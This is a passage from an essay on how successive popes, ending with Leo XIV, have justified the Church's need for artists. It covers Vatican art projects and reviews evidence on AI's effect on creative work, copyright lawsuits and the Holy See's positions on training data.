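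Benedict XVI gave artists the most philosophical reason, recorded in the Holy See Press Office's *Incontro del Santo Padre Benedetto XVI con gli artisti nella Cappella Sistina* (2009). Following Plato, he said that real beauty gives people a healthy shock that hurts a little, pulls them out of their routine and makes them long for something beyond themselves. Art that faces the great questions of life can therefore become a path toward God, which theologians call the *via pulchritudinis*, the way of beauty. He contrasted real beauty with a false beauty that only stirs up the desire to possess and dominate, and ends in indecency or provocation for its own sake.

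Benjamin Sutton of The L Magazine, quoted in The Immanent Frame, a blog about religion and public life, was not impressed. He took Benedict to mean that "we're still in the Renaissance" and that artists should paint pretty clouds. That is a little unfair, since Benedict had just quoted Braque, one of the artists at Assy, on art being "meant to disturb". But Benedict didn't explain how to tell a healthy shock from a gratuitous one. Richier's Christ had shocked people in 1951, and the bishop had judged the shock gratuitous.

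Francis took a greater risk with his guests. Winfield (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the 200 or so artists he received in the same chapel on 23 June 2023 included Andres Serrano, who is best known for *Piss Christ* (1987), a photograph of a crucifix in a tank of his urine. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with artists participating in the meeting organized for the 50th anniversary* (2023), Francis compared artists to the biblical prophets, who say uncomfortable things, and called them his allies on social justice, the environment and concern for the poor. At the end he asked them to interpret the "silent plea" of poor people, who also need beauty and usually have no voice.

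Pope Francis repeated the request in his homily for the Jubilee of Artists, part of the Church's holy year, on 16 February 2025. Francis, who died two months later, was in the hospital with bronchitis, so Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça read the homily in Saint Peter's to artists from more than a hundred countries. The Holy See Press Office's *Holy Mass on the occasion of the Jubilee of Artists* (2025) calls the guardians of beauty "guardians of the Beatitudes", the sayings in which Jesus calls the poor, the hungry and the weeping blessed. Francis also told people who think a wounded world has more urgent needs than art that art "is not a luxury".

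### What is new in Leo's version

The later reasons didn't replace the earlier ones. Leo repeated Paul VI's reason, that artists make God's world accessible. Francis had anticipated Leo's warning about homogenization in 2023, when he complained of "a globalization that standardizes everything". The concern for the human isn't wholly new either, since Francis told the same audience that "the humanness of humanity is dear to me".

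Each reason requires less belief from the artist than the one before. Someone who translates the Church's message has to know it and, if Paul VI was right about sincerity, probably has to believe it. Someone can make beautiful things without believing that beauty leads to God, though Benedict's reason for wanting them depends on that claim. An atheist can speak up for the poor for the same reasons Francis gave. To join an alliance for safeguarding what is human, an artist need only agree that something human is worth keeping and is in some danger.

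Earlier popes worried about despair, injustice and bad art, all of which come from people. Leo added a new danger, a competitor that makes pictures, which changes the kind of need he has in mind. Paul VI, Benedict and Francis needed artists for things they could do, such as explain, disturb or plead. A machine might one day do some of these tolerably well. Leo told the artists that the Church needs them *especially* now, when the useful part of their work is easier to replace, because in his view something is art only if a person is behind it. His argument depends on the claim about an ontological difference, since better image generators would otherwise be a reason for the Church to need artists less.

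### Who decides what is human?

Giuliano suspects that the Church invites art to renew the language of faith but not to question its idea of the human, and her suspicion matters more for this new reason than for the older ones. Her essay centers on the verse in which Jesus calls Peter the rock on which he will build his Church. She writes that the rock has meant both an act of faith, a relationship with something nobody can possess or guarantee, and the foundation of an institution that has lasted through "forms of ownership". She thinks the tension between these meanings never fully disappears. The same tension applies to the Church's idea of the human, since the Church could treat humanity as a mystery that it approaches along with everyone else, or as a definition that it owns and lends to artists.

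Paul VI's 1964 homily supports her suspicion more strongly than her paraphrase does. He said that some modern art wounded him because it offended "us, guardians of the whole of humanity, of the complete definition of man". If the Church already has a complete definition, artists have little to add to it. He apologized for imposing styles, masters and rules on artists, but not for claiming to guard that definition.

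Ilia Delio, a Catholic sister, raises a similar doubt from inside the Church. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, Delio (2026) argues that the encyclical's answer to what it means to be human amounts to "remain", and that this is too small for the tradition it invokes. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit scientist, thought that humanity was still evolving toward God. If he was right, "safeguard" may be the wrong verb, because it implies that humanity is already complete.

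Leo's best reply is the statement in his address that art helps the Church learn about humanity's "aspirations and wounds". In the Italian text, art is a fundamental *place* of listening. He also treated the prisoners in Venice as people with something to teach, which implies that the Church does not already know everything about people. His predecessors give him some support. Paul VI said in 1973 that modern art obliges the Church to know it, and Francis said that neither art nor faith "can leave things simply as they are". Francis even praised irony that exposes cruelty hiding under "the sacred", which invites criticism of the Church itself.

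This answers part of the objection. A doctor may learn a lot about a patient's pain by listening carefully and still make the diagnosis herself. Leo spoke of learning what people long for and what has hurt them, but he didn't say that artists might correct the Church's idea of what a person is. In the same speech he treated one part of that idea as settled, that people have worth simply by virtue of existing and "of being destined for eternity".

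But the Church has changed its mind about what follows from that worth. In his encyclical, Leo recalls how late the Church was to condemn slavery. Artists therefore have room to argue about what human dignity requires and, as the return of Richier's Christ showed, about what a suffering body may look like above an altar. They have much less room to argue that dignity doesn't come from God, or that the difference between people and machines hardly matters. Leo may listen to an artist who thinks so, and the Vatican may even exhibit the work, but the alliance he described presupposes that the difference matters.

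## What does the alliance offer artists now?

So far, the alliance mostly offers artists exhibitions. Leo XIV promised no money, legal help or new program when he proposed it, and none seems to have followed. Bishop Paul Tighe, one of the two secretaries of the Vatican's culture department, described a modest aim in Catholic World Report's *Explaining the Vatican’s engagement with contemporary art*. He said the Vatican wants to honor artists' lives, "encourage them, and show them we are listening".

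### Venice and the Via della Conciliazione

The pavilion that Leo praised to the artists opened in April 2024 in the women's prison on Giudecca. Its curators, Chiara Parisi and Bruno Racine, called it *With My Eyes*. Visitors handed in their phones at the gate, and prisoners led them around. Maurizio Cattelan covered the front of the prison chapel with a picture of two dirty feet. Inside, dozens of bundles of colored fabric and knitting hung from the ceiling, according to Our Sunday Visitor's *Pope Francis praises artists at prestigious international exhibition*. When Francis visited on 28 April, he became the first pope to attend the Biennale.

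The 2026 pavilion, *The Ear is the Eye of the Soul*, ran at two sites from 9 May to 22 November. The dicastery chose 24 artists for it, Harris (2026) reports in *Sound-based Holy See pavilion opens at Venice Biennale*. The curators were Ben Vickers and Hans Ulrich Obrist, the artistic director of London's Serpentine gallery. In a walled garden owned by Carmelite friars, visitors wore headphones and heard one piece blend into the next as they walked, from Brian Eno's music to Patti Smith's poetry. At least some of the compositions, artworks and installations were specially commissioned, according to Wallpaper's *Patti Smith, Brian Eno and FKA Twigs will represent the Vatican* (2026). The other site was a church complex under restoration, which the curators turned into a modern scriptorium, the room where medieval monks and nuns copied books.

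The garden also had an instrument built by Soundwalk Collective, a group of sound artists. According to the design website Parametric Architecture, it picks up wind, insects, vibrations in the soil and electrical activity in plants, and turns them into constantly changing sound. No person chooses the notes, but the collective decided what the instrument picks up and how it responds, much as Anna Ridler decided what her tulip generator was trained on, so Leo can easily count the result as human art. Still, the Vatican evidently doesn't object to art in which a machine works out the details.

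The Vatican's permanent space for contemporary art is much smaller. Conciliazione 5, named after its address on the avenue that leads to Saint Peter's, opened in 2025 with Yan Pei-Ming's portraits of people from a Roman prison. In May 2026 it was showing a painting and a sound work that the British artist George Rouy had made for the space. Cristiano Grisogoni of the dicastery told Harris that Yan and the Swiss painter Vivian Suter would show there in 2027. Donatien Grau, head of contemporary art at the Louvre, curates the program.

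### The Triennial

The largest project is the Catholic Universities Art Triennial, whose first edition is called *Exercises in Empathy*. Seven universities are holding exhibitions, and a final exhibition is due in Venice in 2027. The table follows the official list in the Holy See's *ARTCUT/ Catholic Universities Triennal*, which counts duos and collectives as single entries.

| City | University | Dates in 2026 | Entries |
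|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | Pontifícia Universidade Católica | 27 August to 15 November | 7 |
| Santiago | Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile | 3 September to 22 November | 20 |
| Bogotá | Pontificia Universidad Javeriana | 9 September to November | 13 |
| Boston | Boston College | 23 September to December | 9 |
| Milan | Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore | 6 October to December | 4 |
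| Lisbon | Universidade Católica Portuguesa | 12 October to 15 December | 30 |
| Luanda | Universidade Católica de Angola | 29 October to 20 December | 21 |

The list has 102 artists and groups, counting once the two that appear in two cities. Some can't join an alliance because they have died, including Corita Kent, a former nun who made protest posters (died 1986), and the photographer Francesca Woodman (died 1981). Many of the works aren't new. *Vatican Exhibition Series Centers "Fundamentally Human" Art Over AI*, by Nayyar (2026), includes a photograph of a sculpture from 2013. The press document promises commissions as well as exhibitions but doesn't give their number, a budget or artists' fees.

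Nayyar presents the Triennial as a direct response to Leo's statement that AI systems don't understand what they produce. The press document quotes that statement, and the chief curator, Nuno Crespo, chose a theme that suits it. But Grisogoni was describing the Triennial to the press on 7 May, more than two weeks before the encyclical came out. The dicastery may have known what was in the draft, but it is at least as likely that the dicastery was planning a university art project anyway and found the encyclical a good way to explain it.

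Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who heads the dicastery, also links the project to AI. He says in Smithsonian magazine's *Following Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, the Vatican Announces a New Art Triennial* that insisting on empathy is "an act of hope" when people hand over even emotional processes to algorithms. Three of the seven exhibitions opened after Leo's October address, but the dicastery had scheduled them all before it.

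### "Powered by AI"

Many artists worry more about work than about recognition, and Leo acknowledged this in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026), his 24 January message for the World Day of Social Communications, the Church's annual day on the media. He warned that AI could dismantle a large part of people's creative industry and put the label "Powered by AI" in its place. He feared that people would become passive consumers of "anonymous products without ownership or love", and complained that masterpieces of music, art and literature were turning into "mere training grounds for machines".

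His word "masterpieces" doesn't quite fit the artists' complaint. Most museum masterpieces are out of copyright, so nobody needs permission to train a model on them. The artists who object are usually living illustrators whose recent work developers copied from the web.

In his January message, Leo also proposed an alliance with technology. He wrote that people could make digital tools their allies if they relied on responsibility, cooperation and education, and he named artists among those who should help. By October he had offered an alliance to the artists themselves. The two proposals are compatible, and the earlier one shows again that he isn't asking artists to fight AI.

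The October address probably does not promise artists better living conditions, although its English version seems to. Leo was quoting his UNESCO speech, in *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (Leo XIV, 2026). Just before the quoted passage, he cites John Paul II's statement that people live a truly human life thanks to culture, and defines culture as the way they give meaning to everything they do. The men and women he calls culture's protagonists are therefore people in general. He then turns to the Church's schools, without mentioning pay.

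### Work that has already gone

The best evidence that artists have lost work to AI comes from websites where clients hire freelancers. Researchers compare occupations that AI can partly do with occupations it can't, before and after a new model comes out. In a 2025 study, Ozge Demirci and colleagues found that advertisements for image work such as graphic design and 3D modeling fell by about 17% relative to manual work after the main image generators appeared. Xiang Hui and colleagues found smaller losses for individuals. Freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI got about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less. Those with the best records did no better than the others, and possibly worse.

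The losses are uneven. Ole Teutloff and colleagues studied more than three million freelance advertisements and reported in 2025 that demand for work AI can replace, such as writing and translation, was 20% to 50% lower than expected from earlier trends. The drop was largest for jobs lasting one to three weeks, while demand for skills that complement AI rose. Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining advertisements were for slightly more complex and better paid work, which helps experienced designers but not beginners who need simple jobs to get started.

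These studies cover the first year or so after the models came out. More recently, the data company Bloomberry compared online job advertisements from 2024 and 2025. Advertisements for computer graphic artists fell by 33%, while those for all jobs fell by 8%. This doesn't prove that AI was the cause, since game and film studios were cutting staff for other reasons too.

Translators have faced machine competition the longest. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labor markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Where people used Google Translate more, the number of translators grew more slowly, and they estimate that about 28,000 more translating jobs would otherwise have been created. Most of the period was before ChatGPT.

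Surveys report larger losses but are less reliable, because artists who have lost work have more reason to answer. In 2024, the Society of Authors, a British union, found that 26% of the illustrators and 36% of the translators who replied had already lost work to generative AI. In 2025, the Association of Illustrators put the figure for illustrators at about a third. Losses in these surveys are also easy to confuse with fears. When Clementine Collett of Cambridge University surveyed 258 British novelists in 2025, 39% said AI had already reduced their income, while 85% expected it to in future.

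Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records and found that chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations. These included journalists and marketing staff but not illustrators or musicians. The workers were also mostly employees, whose pay changes slowly, whereas clients can drop freelancers at short notice.

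### Musicians and the forecasts

Measured losses are harder to find in music. Recorded music brought in $29.6 billion worldwide in 2024, up 4.8%, according to the record companies' federation IFPI. Deezer said in 2025 that fully AI-generated songs made up a third of the new songs it received but only about 0.5% of what people played, so listeners had hardly switched. But total revenue can rise while some musicians lose out, and those most at risk write background music for advertisements and videos, where few people notice who made it. No good study seems to have measured their incomes.

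The most quoted figure for musicians is a forecast published in December 2024 by CISAC, the international federation of the societies that collect royalties for creators. CISAC predicted that by 2028 AI would put at risk 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of film and television creators' revenue. UNESCO gave the same percentages in a February 2026 report on cultural policy. The match suggests that both sets of figures come from one forecast, so the UNESCO report is probably not independent confirmation.

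The prediction for 2028 might still prove right. It assumes that AI-made music will take a large share of the market and that the law will stay as it was, and either assumption could be wrong. CISAC also has an interest in the result, since it campaigns for AI companies to pay its members. Its societies collected a record of nearly €14 billion in royalties in 2024, but that neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

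Leo's warning that much of the creative industry could be dismantled is therefore also a forecast. The evidence supports the narrower claim that short, cheap commissions for pictures and translations have become noticeably scarcer. The evidence is weakest for music, which he also said AI systems increasingly produce.

Most of the artists in these studies don't work with the Vatican. It works with artists like Brian Eno, who is unlikely to lose commissions to a music generator, and Mona Hatoum, whose installations museums buy because she made them. An illustrator who used to draw birthday cards gains almost nothing from an exhibition in Lisbon. The Church could probably help such people more by buying their work. Its more than 200,000 parishes, along with its schools and publishers, constantly need pictures, hymns and translations. If even a small share of them paid people for this work, the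 money would reach many more artists than the 2026 pavilion and the Triennial, which together have about 126 places.

### Consent, payment and disclosure

Artists' organizations mostly ask AI developers to get permission before training on someone's work, to pay for it, and to disclose what they used. More than 10,000 artists, including the composer Max Richter and the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, signed a statement in October 2024 that called unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to their livelihoods.

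Courts haven't settled whether developers need permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training a language model on books was fair use, an American exception to copyright. Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, said Meta had won mainly because the authors argued their case badly. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies.

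European courts disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, finding that the model doesn't store the pictures it learned from. A week later a court in Munich ruled for the German music society GEMA against OpenAI, reasoning that ChatGPT must contain song lyrics because it could reproduce them almost word for word. Both findings fit the research on generators, which memorize some of their training pictures but don't keep most of them.

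The case that matters most to illustrators is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which three American artists filed in January 2023. The court's most recent schedule puts the trial in 2027. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, but a victory would mainly help artists who own famous characters.

Licenses have come faster than court judgments, especially in music. The big record companies sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. By the end of 2025, Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner with both, in deals that included plans for licensed services. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM introduced a license that lets AI companies train on its members' songs in exchange for a share of the companies' revenue. HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a title in 2024 to let an AI company train on their work, and they could refuse. Illustrators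 have fewer such deals, partly because most have no publisher or collecting society that could negotiate for them.

### What the Holy See has backed

The Holy See has clearly supported one kind of disclosure, labels on AI-generated material. In his January message, Leo XIV asked that such material be "clearly marked and distinguished from content created by humans". European law now partly requires these labels. They show viewers what they are looking at, but they don't show an illustrator whether a company used her pictures.

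He came close to addressing artists' consent in the next sentence, where he wrote that the "sovereign ownership of the work of journalists and other content creators must be protected". An artist could reasonably quote that to an AI company, but Leo was addressing media companies. He asked the developers of AI models to be transparent so that *users* could give informed consent, and said nothing about the people whose work the models learn from. He didn't mention payment when addressing either group.

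The Holy See's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) offers artists less than one might expect, because it treats data as something to share. Paragraph 67 lists patents, algorithms and data among the goods meant for everyone, and paragraph 108 also describes data as a shared good. The idea comes from an old Catholic teaching that the earth's goods belong to all, so private property is legitimate but never absolute. A developer could use this to argue that an illustrator shouldn't be able to withhold a picture, because data is for everyone.

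The illustrator has a good answer, since Leo complains in paragraph 67 that these goods "remain concentrated in the hands of a few". A company that collects millions of pictures for free and charges for the result seems a better example of that than someone who refuses to hand over her drawings. But Leo suggests wider sharing and access as the remedy. Making the finished model free for everyone might satisfy paragraph 67, but the illustrator would still have no veto or fee.

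Paragraph 178 is more useful to her. In the Holy See text, Leo asks that people be able to decide how data is used, "by whom and for whose benefit", which is almost exactly what artists' organizations want. But he was writing about health records and genetic data, which companies collect from poor regions. An illustration doesn't describe its maker the way a blood test describes a patient. Artists would have to argue that their work is personal in another way, as John Paul II did when he called a work of art a disclosure of the artist's being.

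Leo also says in paragraph 152 that higher profits can't justify choices that "systematically sacrifice jobs", and in paragraph 156 that companies introducing AI should take "verifiable measures" to protect and retrain their workers. These demands are fairly specific, but they only fit workers who have an employer. A magazine that stops commissioning a freelance illustrator hasn't dismissed her, and no one owes her retraining. In paragraph 155 he urges labor unions to represent new types of worker, which could include her.

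The Holy See has endorsed labels and, in general terms, creators' ownership. It doesn't seem to have backed payment for training data, taken a side in any of the lawsuits or supported a particular bill. The Vatican's publishing house claims copyright in the Pope's own texts, including Leo XIV's address to the artists, so indifference to copyright is not the reason.

### The Vatican's own use of AI

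The Vatican uses AI for heritage work. In November 2024 it presented a digital model of Saint Peter's Basilica, which Microsoft and the French company Iconem had built from about 400,000 photographs. AI helped join the photographs and find cracks and missing mosaic pieces that were hard to see from the ground. Nobody lost a commission, and the mosaic restorers got a better list of what needs repair. The project is close to what Leo calls desirable in paragraph 152, which is technology that supports human work.

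Translation is a less comfortable example, since translators are among those who have lost the most. In 2026 the basilica introduced AI-assisted live translation of Masses, which visitors can read on their phones in up to 60 languages. The Vatican would never have hired interpreters for 60 languages at every Mass, so the service probably replaces few people, and a pilgrim from Korea can now follow the readings. But many clients who have stopped paying translators for small jobs could give a similar explanation, and in some cases it would be true.
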